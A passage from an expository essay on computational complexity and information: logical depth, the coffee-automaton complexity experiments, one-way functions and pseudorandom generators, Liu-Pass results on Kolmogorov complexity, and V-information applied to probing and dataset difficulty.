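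The first inequality is easier to prove. Let $p$ and $d$ be the model program and input that give $x$ its sophistication, so that $p(d) = x$ and the two together are at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest program for $x$. Joining them into one program for $x$ adds only a logarithmic number of bits. Because $p$ must halt on every input, a second program can run $p$ on all inputs of the same length as $d$, one after another, and still halt. This second program takes at least as long as $p$ takes on $d$, and it only needs to contain $p$ and the length of $d$. So the time needed to produce $x$ is at most about $BB(|p|)$, and converting that time back into bits gives about $|p|$, the sophistication.

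The logarithmic allowance in the significance level is necessary. Antunes and colleagues found strings whose converted depth is nearly equal to their length, but whose sophistication stays below a fixed bound regardless of length.

The conversion also removes Kolmogorov's worry about the choice of computer, since switching between ordinary machines changes the converted depth by at most a constant. But all feasible computations look alike on the time scale it uses, because the Busy Beaver function grows faster than any computable function. For the simplest kind of Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, the longest finite run with five internal states is 47,176,870 steps. With six states, it exceeds a tower of powers of 10 fifteen levels high.

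A computer running at $10^{18}$ steps a second since the Big Bang would have performed fewer than $10^{36}$ steps. A program that counts to $10^{36}$ needs only a few dozen bits more than one that stops at once. A string that takes a millisecond to produce and one that takes the age of the universe can therefore have almost the same converted depth, differing by an amount comparable to the logarithmic terms that the theorem ignores. Even the million-bit string constructed with a limit of $2^{2^n}$ steps has a converted depth no greater than $K(x)$, perhaps a few hundred bits. The theorem is correct, but a physical observer cannot use it to decide which strings take a long time to produce.

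### Cream in coffee

Aaronson and colleagues knew of no efficient way to approximate sophistication or logical depth for their simulated coffee, even with limits on computation, so they blurred a picture of the cup and measured how well the result compressed.

The cup is a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell has one particle, and each step swaps one pair of neighbouring particles of different kinds. In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and at each step every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction.

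To estimate entropy, the researchers compressed the full grid with the file compressor gzip. To estimate complexity, they replaced each cell with the average over a small square around it, sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed, and compressed the result. This smoothed picture is roughly how the cup looks from a few feet away, and they call its complexity "apparent complexity". It amounts to a two-part code with only one permitted model, the set of all grids that produce the same smoothed picture.

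In both versions, estimated entropy rose, while estimated complexity rose and then fell. Maximum entropy grew in proportion to the number of cells in the grid, and maximum complexity grew in proportion to the width of the cup. The time to reach maximum complexity also grew with the number of cells.

Part of the rise came from the measurement. When cream shades smoothly into coffee, some row of the blurred picture lies on the border between two categories. Tiny random fluctuations push its cells to one side or the other, and the resulting speckle makes the gzip file larger. The researchers corrected for this by using seven categories and changing any cell within one category of its row's majority to the majority category. The curve for the interacting cup still rose and fell, but the curve for the non-interacting cup flattened to a lower level.

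They also proved that the non-interacting cup never becomes complex by this kind of measure. Its particles move independently, so the expected amount of cream in a square depends only on the square's row and the time. If the squares are large enough, the actual amounts almost certainly stay close to the expected ones. Correcting each square by at most one shade then gives a picture that a program can calculate from the grid size and the number of steps. The picture's complexity is at most about $\log_2 n + \log_2 t$ bits for an $n \times n$ grid after $t$ steps.

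The evidence for the interacting cup is only numerical. Compressed file sizes give upper bounds on complexity, so a better compressor might find a much shorter description. Aaronson and colleagues left a proof of high complexity as an open problem.

A mathematical argument gives reason to doubt that such a proof exists for this cup. Swapping two identical particles changes nothing, so apart from steps that have no effect, the interacting rule is the same as swapping random neighbouring cells whatever they contain. Under that rule each particle on its own follows a random walk, and the expected amount of cream again depends only on the row and the time. Because particles cannot share a cell, the total amount of cream in a large square also tends to vary less than it would with independent particles. The argument for low complexity therefore also seems to apply to the interacting cup, once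 the squares are large enough. The rise that remained after the correction may come from random fluctuations that the blurring was too fine to average out.

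## When does a deterministic process look random?

A program that stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits adds no randomness. It can output at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of that length, so an observer with unlimited time could list every possible output and recognize any one of them. A bounded observer cannot make that list, but may be able to detect the pattern in a quicker way.

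The observer must also not know the seed. A short, fast program can recognize the digits of π by computing them, even though they look irregular. No single string can look random to every efficient observer, because some test contains a copy of it to compare against. The definitions below therefore concern a process that starts from a random, unknown seed.

### One-way functions

A function $f$ is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert. Some polynomial-time algorithm computes $f$, but no efficient algorithm, given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, list factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems as the best-known sources of candidates. A quantum computer could break candidates based on the first two.

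No one has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because a guess at $x$ can be checked by running $f$ once, so $f$ would be easy to invert if P = NP. But P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. It means only that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of certain problems, and those instances could be rare and hard to produce. A one-way function makes it easy to produce hard instances with known solutions, by choosing $x$ at random and computing $f(x)$. The problem is then to find $x$ from $f(x)$.

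In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. P versus NP itself was still open on December 3, when Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%, up from 95% before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that a proof now felt close.

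The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does not rule out one-way functions, because the new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time. Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm does not improve on existing methods for other hard problems such as Subset Sum, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

A particular candidate for a one-way function could turn out to be easy to invert even if one-way functions exist. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) notes that AI could find shortcuts for the problems behind modern encryption whether or not P = NP. But Leonid Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. It reads the first $\log n$ bits of its input as a program and runs that program on the rest. If a one-way function exists, its program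 has some fixed length, so a random input selects it about once in $n$ tries. Levin's function is therefore hard to invert on at least about one input in $n$, and a standard method described below strengthens it.

The results below about generators assume that one-way functions exist. Secret-key encryption and digital signatures also need only this assumption. Public-key encryption, which the garrison uses, seems to need a stronger one.

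### What it means to pass every efficient test

A test is an algorithm $A$ that reads a string and outputs 1 ("accept") or 0. Its advantage in telling distribution $X$ from distribution $Y$ is

$$|\Pr[A(X)=1] - \Pr[A(Y)=1]|.$$

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. A pseudorandom generator efficiently stretches a short random seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses.

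A bad generator might copy its 256-bit seed and append the seed's parity bit (1 if the number of ones is odd). Each output bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a test that recomputes the parity accepts every output of the generator and only half of all 257-bit strings, so the test's advantage is 1/2.

In this example a predictor can compute the last bit from the ones before it. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a distribution on $n$-bit strings is pseudorandom if and only if, for every $i$, no efficient predictor that sees the first $i$ bits can guess the next one noticeably better than a coin toss. The forward direction is easy, because a good predictor gives a good test, which accepts when the prediction matches the actual bit.

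The other direction uses the hybrid argument, which changes one distribution into another in small steps. Suppose a test accepts 60% of a generator's 1,000-bit outputs and 50% of random strings. Let $H_i$ be the distribution of strings whose first $i$ bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin tosses. Then $H_0$ is random and $H_{1000}$ is the generator's output. The acceptance rate rises by 0.1 over 1,000 steps, so it rises by at least 0.0001 in some step from $H_i$ to $H_{i+1}$.

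That step gives a predictor for bit $i+1$. It takes the first $i$ bits, tosses a coin for the next bit, fills in the rest with more coin tosses and runs the test. If the test accepts, it predicts the bit it tossed, and otherwise the opposite bit. If $p_i$ is the acceptance rate on $H_i$, the predictor is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + p_{i+1} - p_i,$$

which is at least 0.5001 here. The advantage shrank by a factor of 1,000, the length of the string, and dividing by a polynomial cannot make a useful advantage negligible.

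Language models and many file compressors work by predicting the next symbol. By Yao's theorem, if an efficient test can distinguish data from coin tosses, some efficient predictor can guess the next symbol better than chance, though someone still has to find that predictor.

### Hard-core bits

A one-way function can reveal much of its input. If $f$ is one-way, so is the function that applies $f$ to the first half of its input and copies the second half. Building a pseudorandom generator requires a specific bit that stays hidden, called a hard-core bit. This bit is easy to compute from $x$, but no efficient algorithm can predict it from $f(x)$ noticeably better than by guessing.

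In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Levin found a hard-core bit that works for every one-way function. Choose a random string $r$ as long as $x$ and make it public. The hidden bit is the parity of the bits of $x$ at the positions where $r$ has a 1:

$$\langle x, r\rangle = x_1 r_1 + x_2 r_2 + \dots + x_n r_n \bmod 2.$$

The proof shows how to recover $x$ using any good predictor of this bit. Recovery is simple if the predictor is right for every $r$. When $r$ has a single 1, at position $i$, the predictor outputs $x_i$, so $n$ queries reveal all of $x$.

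A predictor that is right for only 90% of strings might be wrong on exactly those $n$ questions. We can instead ask about a random $r$, and then about $r$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. The two true parities differ exactly when $x_i = 1$. Each question is a uniformly random string, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 20%, and a majority vote over many random choices of $r$ gives $x_i$.

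If the predictor is right only 51% of the time, at least one of its two answers could be wrong 98% of the time, which makes the vote useless. Goldreich and Levin guess one of the two answers instead of asking the predictor for it. Suppose $x$ has 256 bits. The algorithm chooses 21 random strings and guesses the parity of $x$ with each. It can try all $2^{21}$ sets of guesses, about two million. Adding the strings together modulo 2 in every combination gives about two million new strings, and the correct guesses determine the parity of $x$ with every one of them. The predictor is now needed only for the flipped strings. With the correct guesses, two million votes per bit recover all 256 bits with probability above two thirds. The votes are not fully independent, but the calculation requires only that any two of them be independent, which they are. Each set of guesses gives a candidate for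 $x$, and applying $f$ to each candidate shows which one is right.

This method requires the observer to choose which strings to ask about. An observer who sees unreliable parities only for random strings faces the noisy parity problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

The first generator follows at once when $f$ is a permutation, meaning that it maps the $n$-bit strings onto one another without collisions. Its seed is the pair $(x, r)$ and its output is

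$$f(x),\ r,\ \langle x, r\rangle.$$

The first $2n$ bits are exactly uniform, and the last bit is unpredictable from them. By Yao's theorem, the whole string of $2n+1$ bits is pseudorandom.

### From one extra bit to a million

A generator that turns $k$ bits into $k+1$ can produce any number of bits if each run outputs one of the $k+1$ bits and the other $k$ become the seed for the next run.

A second hybrid argument shows that the output still looks random to any feasible test after a million steps. Let $H_i$ now be the distribution in which the first $i$ output bits are coin tosses and the generator produces the rest from a fresh random seed. Neighboring hybrids differ only in whether one batch of $k+1$ bits came from the generator or from coin tosses. A test with advantage $\varepsilon$ on the million-bit output therefore gives a test with advantage at least $\varepsilon/1{,}000{,}000$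 on a single step. If no feasible test has an advantage above $2^{-60}$ on one step, none has an advantage above about $10^{-12}$ on the whole output.

Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved in 1999 that a pseudorandom generator can be built from any one-way function, whether or not the function is a permutation. Conversely, a generator that at least doubles the length of its seed is one-way. Almost no random string of the same length as the output has a seed that produces it, so an algorithm that could find seeds for the generator's outputs would also distinguish them from random strings.

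### Entropy for a bounded observer

When a pseudorandom generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string, the output has at most 256 bits of entropy, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a string with a million bits of entropy. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby turned this into a definition, now called HILL entropy after their initials. A distribution $X$ has HILL entropy of at least $k$ if it is computationally indistinguishable from some distribution whose true entropy is at least $k$. "Entropy" here usually means min-entropy, the surprisal of the most likely outcome.

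Yao had earlier proposed a definition based on compression. $X$ has Yao entropy of at least $k$ if no efficient compressor and decompressor can do better on it than on a source with $k$ bits of entropy. This means that, for any $\ell < k$, an efficient pair that compresses $X$ to $\ell$ bits recovers it with probability at most $2^{\ell - k}$, plus a negligible amount. The generator's output has a million bits of computational entropy under both definitions.

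High HILL entropy implies high Yao entropy, because anyone with an unusually successful compressor can test a string by compressing it, decompressing it and checking whether the original comes back. The reverse may not hold. Chun-Yuan Hsiao, Chi-Jen Lu and Leonid Reyzin (2007) showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that data can be hard to compress yet distinguishable from anything of high entropy, at least when the observer also sees some related data.

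For the garrison, the order has no entropy given the public key and ciphertext. But an efficient test cannot distinguish the true order paired with the ciphertext from an independently drawn order paired with the same ciphertext. The order therefore keeps its full 0.47 bits of computational entropy.

When $f$ is not a permutation, $f(x)$ may be far from uniform, so appending a hard-core bit is not enough. Håstad and colleagues instead use $f$ to build a distribution with slightly more computational entropy than true entropy. This gap lets them combine many independent samples and hash the result down to a string that looks uniform and is longer than its seed.

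### Detecting hidden regularity in general

The quantity $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $t$ steps. It is mildly hard on average if, for some polynomial $p$, every efficient algorithm gets it wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings, for every sufficiently large $n$. Liu and Pass proved that, for every polynomial time limit $t(n) \ge (1+\varepsilon)n$ with $\varepsilon > 0$, one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average.

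"Mildly" matters because a trivial method does very well. Most strings have no short description, so answering $n$, the string's length, is almost always close to correct. For 1,024-bit strings, this answer is within 20 bits of the true value, up to a constant, for all but about one in a million. Liu and Pass showed that any efficient algorithm that does even slightly better would break every one-way function.

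The one-way function built from the hardness of $K^t$ takes as input a length $\ell$ and a string of random bits. It runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t(n)$ steps and outputs $\ell$ along with whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert this function could find $K^t(z)$ for a string $z$ by trying to invert $(1,z)$, then $(2,z)$, and so on until one succeeds. The inverter would also return the shortest program.

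There is a difficulty, because the inverter may work only on typical outputs of the function, while $z$ is a uniformly random string. But every $n$-bit string has a program of at most $n+c$ bits for some constant $c$. The function therefore outputs each string, paired with the length of its shortest program, with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{n+c}\cdot 2^{-(n+c)}.$$

That is smaller than the uniform probability $2^{-n}$ by a factor of only $2^c(n+c)$, so an inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs also rarely fails on random strings. This proves that every efficient inverter fails at least a small fraction of the time. Another of Yao's theorems strengthens the function by requiring the inverter to solve many independent copies at once.

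In the other direction, suppose one-way functions exist. Then pseudorandom generators exist too. A generator's outputs have short, fast programs, which random strings almost never have, so an algorithm that always computed $K^t$ correctly could tell the two apart. But if a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, an algorithm that is only usually right could be wrong on every output, because the outputs are a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings. Liu and Pass therefore construct a generator that adds only about $\log n$ bits to its seed and loses almost none of the seed's entropy. Its outputs can make up, say, one in a million of all strings of their length. An algorithm that is wrong on one string in ten million must then be right on at least 90% of the generator's outputs.

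The theorem concerns uniformly random strings, which are mostly noise, but data usually come from a process with regularities. Two related results cover that case. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient random process produces data that are hard, on average, to compress almost to their Kolmogorov complexity. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient process is hard to extrapolate, meaning that no efficient algorithm can take the first part of its output and sample continuations with the right probabilities. Efficient methods can therefore find nearly all the regularity in data from every efficient process exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

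The same line of work suggests a route from P ≠ NP to one-way functions. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), if NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist exactly when approximating a certain average form of Kolmogorov complexity is NP-hard. No one has yet proved that this approximation is NP-hard.

### Simple models that satisfy a class of tests

Suppose headquarters encrypts the date each evening with a secret key and attacks if the result is odd and the weather is dry. The date and the weather completely determine whether it attacks. But if the cipher is secure, an efficient observer without the key can do no better than a model that gives an attack probability 1/2 on dry evenings and 0 on wet ones. The weather is structure that the observer can use, and the rest looks like coin tosses.

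Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan (2009) proved that such a split always exists, without any assumption about cryptography. Let $g(x)$, between 0 and 1, be the true probability of some outcome in situation $x$, and let $F$ be any class of tests with values between 0 and 1. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a model $h$, built from on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests in $F$, such that

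$$|\mathbb{E}[f(x)(g(x)-h(x))]| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } F.$$

However complicated $g$ is, the size of the model depends only on the tests and on $\varepsilon$.

The proof starts with the model $h(x) = 1/2$ everywhere and corrects it repeatedly. If some test $f$ in $F$ violates the condition, the proof adds $\varepsilon f(x)$ to $h(x)$ or subtracts it, whichever reduces the discrepancy, then replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Each correction lowers the average squared difference between $g$ and $h$ by at least $\varepsilon^2$. That difference starts at no more than 1/4, so the process stops after at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, which is 2,500 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

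Running the finished model requires evaluating at most 2,500 tests. Finding it can be much harder, because each correction requires a search for a test that the current model fails. If $F$ contains every circuit of a thousand gates, it has far too many tests to try one by one. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to one in a million also raises the limit on corrections to 250 billion. The guarantee covers only the tests in $F$, and a slightly larger class may find more structure in what $h$ leaves as noise.

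Cynthia Dwork, Michael Kim and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to predictions about individuals, such as a patient's chance of recovery. They call a predictor outcome indistinguishable if no test in a given class can tell actual outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predicted probabilities. If the tests use only the individual and the outcome, the predictor's average error must be small on every group the tests can pick out. If they also use the prediction, the predictor must be calibrated within those groups, so about 70% of the patients in each group who were given a 70% chance must recover. A predictor can pass all these tests even if every outcome was already determined, so passing them does not show that the process is random.

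### What a good model of pseudorandom data looks like

A generator's output leaves an efficient model with almost nothing to use. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proved this for log loss. Let $D$ be the distribution of a generator's $n$-bit outputs, $U$ the uniform distribution and $\mu$ a model whose probabilities are efficient to compute. The model must also give every string at least some minimum probability, which may be exponentially small. Neural networks usually satisfy this condition because their final step never gives any token a probability of zero. If

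$$D(D\,\|\,\mu) \le D(D\,\|\,U),$$

so that the model fits the generator's output at least as well as coin tosses do, then $D(U\,\|\,\mu)$ is negligible. A model that minimizes log loss on the generator's output must therefore be almost exactly uniform.

The proof uses each string's excess codelength, which is the number of bits a code built from $\mu$ uses beyond the $n$ bits of a uniform code. The average excess over the generator's outputs is zero or less, by assumption. The average over truly random strings is $D(U\,\|\,\mu)$, which is never negative. Because the excess can be computed efficiently, a noticeable difference between the two averages would give a test that breaks the generator. So the average over random strings can be at most negligibly above zero.

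When a pseudorandom generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's true distribution differs from the uniform one by at least 999,744 bits of KL divergence, but the best efficient model captures none of this difference. Finzi and colleagues likewise proved that such output is almost entirely noise when measured by epiplexity. Both results average over random seeds, so a model cannot succeed by having the right seed built in.

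Fortnow also describes a case where a good efficient model exists but no efficient learner can find it. The data are pairs $(f_k(x), x)$, where $f_k$ is a block cipher such as AES with a fixed secret key $k$ and $x$ is a random block of 128 bits. A model that contains the key can decrypt the first block to predict the second, so it needs 128 bits per pair. To a model without the key, the two blocks look unrelated, so it needs 256 bits. As with the random numbers in JAX, the better model is small and fast, but an efficient algorithm that learned it from the data would break the cipher.

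## How much information can a given class of predictors use?

A distribution is pseudorandom only if no efficient test can tell it from coin tosses. Most real observers have far less computational ability than these tests allow. A hospital's risk score may just add up weighted measurements, and a neural network can compute only what its size and layout allow. Xu and colleagues defined $\mathcal{V}$-information to measure how much a particular kind of observer can learn from data, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of predictors that observer can use.

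Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and outputs a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the possible values of $Y$. It also outputs a distribution $f[\varnothing]$ when it gets no input. The V-entropy of $Y$ is the lowest expected log loss that predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ can approach, either without input or with $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[\varnothing](Y)}\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[X](Y)}\right],$$

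where $f$ ranges over $\mathcal{V}$.

V-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is the drop from the first to the second:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The set $\mathcal{V}$ must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. Whenever some predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ outputs a distribution $P$, the set must also contain a predictor that outputs $P$ for every input, and also when it gets no input. Xu and colleagues proved that, under this condition, V-information is never negative and is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

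Both properties can fail without the condition. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated coin tosses, and every predictor given $X$ must assign 90% probability to one side of $Y$. The expected loss rises from 1 bit to 1.74, so the V-information is −0.74 bits. Or suppose predictors of the garrison's orders must give both orders equal odds when they have no input, but may assign 90% to "hold" when they have one. Any irrelevant input, such as a lottery number, would then seem to provide 0.53 bits.

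### Exclusive-or

Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair bits, and let $Y$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Together, $A$ and $B$ determine $Y$, so the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with $Y$.

Now let $\mathcal{V}$ be logistic regression. It computes a score $z = w_1A + w_2B + c$ and gives $Y=1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Without input, its best prediction is 1/2, which gives a loss of 1 bit. The table shows its scores for the four cases, first with only the raw bits as input, then with the product $AB$ as an additional input and suitable weights.

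| $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ | Score from the raw bits | Score with $AB$ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $c$ | $-k$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $c + w_2$ | $k$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $c + w_1$ | $k$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $c + w_1 + w_2$ | $-k$ |

With the raw bits, the two scores for $Y=0$ have the same sum as the two scores for $Y=1$, namely $2c + w_1 + w_2$, so the predictor cannot score the $Y=1$ cases higher on average. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing the two scores in each pair with their average never raises the total loss. This makes all four scores equal, so the predictor gives the same probability in every case. The best such probability is 1/2, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. The raw bits therefore have zero V-information about $Y$.

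With the product $AB$ as a third input, $Y$ is a linear function of the inputs, $Y = A + B - 2AB$. Weights of $2k$, $2k$ and $-4k$ with a constant of $-k$ give a score of $k$ when $Y=1$ and $-k$ when $Y=0$. At $k=10$ the loss is about 0.00007 bits, and it approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the V-information is 1 bit.

The mutual information was 1 bit both before and after computing $AB$, consistent with the data processing inequality. Letting the predictor multiply the raw bits itself before the regression would have had the same effect as computing $AB$ in advance. Xu and colleagues explain representation learning in this way. A network that turns pixels into features cannot increase the mutual information with the label, but it can put that information in a form that a simple final layer can use.

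A classifier can do better than guessing even when the V-information is zero. Suppose logistic regression predicts the XOR of two independent, uniformly random bits. If its score is positive unless both bits are 0, the sign of the score is right in three cases out of four. Its log loss is still at least 1 bit, because the penalty in the fourth case is at least as large as the combined gains in the other three. If $\mathcal{V}$ instead contains predictors that threshold such a score at zero and then choose any probability for each side, the V-information is 0.31 bits.

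### Special cases

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. The expected loss of a predictor is $H(Y \mid X)$ plus the average KL divergence of the true distribution from its prediction, which is zero when the predictor outputs the true distribution.

Linear regression gives another familiar quantity. Let each prediction be a normal distribution with a fixed variance of 1/2, whose mean is a linear function of $X$ (or a constant when there is no input). The log loss in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, is then the squared error plus a constant. V-information is the reduction in mean squared error, which for a single number $Y$ is

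$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

where $R^2$ is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains.

When the predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ have a fixed variance, the V-information depends on the units of $Y$. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal, $R^2$ is 0.5 and $Y$ has a variance of one square metre. The mutual information is 0.5 bits in any units, but the V-information is 0.72 bits if $Y$ is in metres and about 7,200 bits if it is in centimetres. "Usable" information can exceed the mutual information because predictors with the wrong fixed variance do very badly without $X$, so adding $X$ can improve their predictions a great deal. If the predictors can also fit the variance, the V-information is exactly 0.5 bits.

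Adding predictors to a family can never raise its V-entropy, with or without input. But it can lower V-information, which is the V-entropy without input minus the V-entropy with input. V-information can't exceed mutual information if the family can match the true distribution of $Y$ without input, as most classifiers can.

### Direction

Unlike mutual information, V-information can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, a random number from 0 to 3 and its parity share 1 bit of mutual information. Given the parity, a logistic model can predict the number as well as possible by dividing the probability equally between the two numbers with that parity, so it gets the full bit. But logistic regression on the number gets only 0.15 bits about the parity, because its predicted probability can only rise or only fall from 0 to 3, while the parity alternates.

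Xu and colleagues argue that if, for example, $h$ is a one-way function and $\mathcal{V}$ contains everything computable in polynomial time, $X$ has far more usable information about $h(X)$ than $h(X)$ has about $X$. Whether this holds depends on what it means to compute a prediction. If $h$ never gives two inputs the same output, a predictor that sees $h(X)$ could assign probability 1 to the $x$ that satisfies $h(x) = h(X)$. Finding its probability for any proposed $x$ takes one evaluation of $h$, and its log loss is zero, but it doesn't help find $x$. The asymmetry returns if predictors have to predict $X$ one bit at a time, because anyone could then invert $h$ by drawing guesses from a predictor with low enough loss.

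Direction and distance can both help recover how data arose. Xu and colleagues made videos in which two handwritten digits move by deterministic rules. Mutual information is the same for every pair of frames, so it cannot be used to tell which frames are neighbours. V-information for a neural image model tended to be higher between nearby frames, and they used it to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. They also used V-information to predict which genes regulate which others in simulated data for 20 genes, and these predictions were more accurate than those made with four estimators of mutual information.

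### Estimating it from data

To estimate V-information from $N$ samples, one finds the predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ with the lowest average loss on those samples, with and without the input, and subtracts. Suppose that every predictor's log-probabilities, in nats, lie between $-B$ and $B$. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimate $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ then satisfies

$$|\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}} - I_{\mathcal{V}}| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

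with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ can fit random plus and minus signs attached to $N$ samples. For families of limited complexity it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With $B=5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the other term is 0.30 nats for 10,000 samples and 0.03 for a million.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the bound is useless. When no two samples have the same input, some function maps each input to its label and has zero loss on the sample, even if $X$ is pure noise. The estimated information is then the entire entropy of the labels.

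Estimators of mutual information have to avoid this in some other way, and Xu and colleagues describe how two popular ones fail. The InfoNCE estimator trains a network to pick out the true partner of each $x$ from a batch of $N$ candidates. Its estimate cannot exceed $\log N$, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. The NWJ estimator has no such limit, but at its optimum, its variance with $N$ samples is at least $(e^{I}-1)/N$, where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats. If $I$ is 20 nats and $N$ is 10,000, the standard deviation is at least 220 nats.

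In *When Does Text Inform?*, Andrews and Mengaldo (2026) compared six estimators on a problem with a known answer. They generated a signal along with text notes that described its next move correctly, mostly described the opposite, or had nothing to do with it. All six estimators ranked the correct notes highest. Most also ranked the wrong notes above the irrelevant ones, since a predictor can learn to reverse a note that is usually wrong.

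The estimators differed more on seven real datasets where text added little. MINE, a neural estimator of mutual information, fell to around zero or below, while InfoNCE gave inflated and unstable values. A linear form of V-information remained stable, but it measures only what a linear regression can get from a particular numerical encoding of the text.

### Conditional and pointwise versions

Someone who already knows $B$ may want to know what $X$ adds. Conditional V-information measures this:

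$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X).$$

In the exclusive-or example, $A$ alone provides no information about $Y$. Once $B$ is known, $A$ provides 1 bit for a family of predictors that can multiply their inputs.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this measure to study language models in *Conditional probing* (2021). A probe is a small predictor trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activations. The input layer identifies the word, and later layers add context, which can show whether "run" is a noun or a verb. A deep layer may retain information from the context but lose information about the word itself. Subtracting the input layer's score from the deep layer's score would understate what the deep layer adds, so Hewitt and colleagues gave the probe both layers at once.

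For ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers, simple subtraction had suggested that the first layer added 0.20 bits about part of speech and the second added 0.16. The conditional values were 0.22 and 0.20, so the apparent decline between layers was half as large. In the larger model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information from context persisted into much deeper layers than subtraction had indicated. These values do not account for how many examples a probe needs, which codelength-based probing does.

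Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for single examples, called pointwise V-information or PVI. If $g'$ is the best predictor with input and $g$ the best without, then

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y).$$

V-information is the average of pointwise V-information over the distribution. Suppose one evening in five is dry, and a garrison attacks on half of all dry evenings and never on wet ones. Without a weather report, the best prediction is a 0.1 probability of attack. On a dry evening with an attack, the report is worth 2.32 bits. On a dry evening without one, it is worth −0.85 bits, because it made an attack seem more likely. The average over all evenings, including wet ones, is 0.27 bits.

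Ethayarajh and colleagues estimated PVI by training the language model BERT twice, once with the text and once with an empty input. They judged some of the lowest-PVI examples in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, to be mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed.", which CoLA labels ungrammatical and which had a PVI of −3.51 bits.

They also studied SNLI, a test of whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They removed parts of the input and measured the average PVI, in bits, for each correct answer:

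| Correct answer | Both sentences | Both, with words shuffled | Hypothesis only | Premise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 |
| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 |
| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 |

About half of the usable information in SNLI is available from the hypothesis alone, although the task is meant to test how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Word order also hardly matters. A high score on SNLI is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason from one sentence to another.

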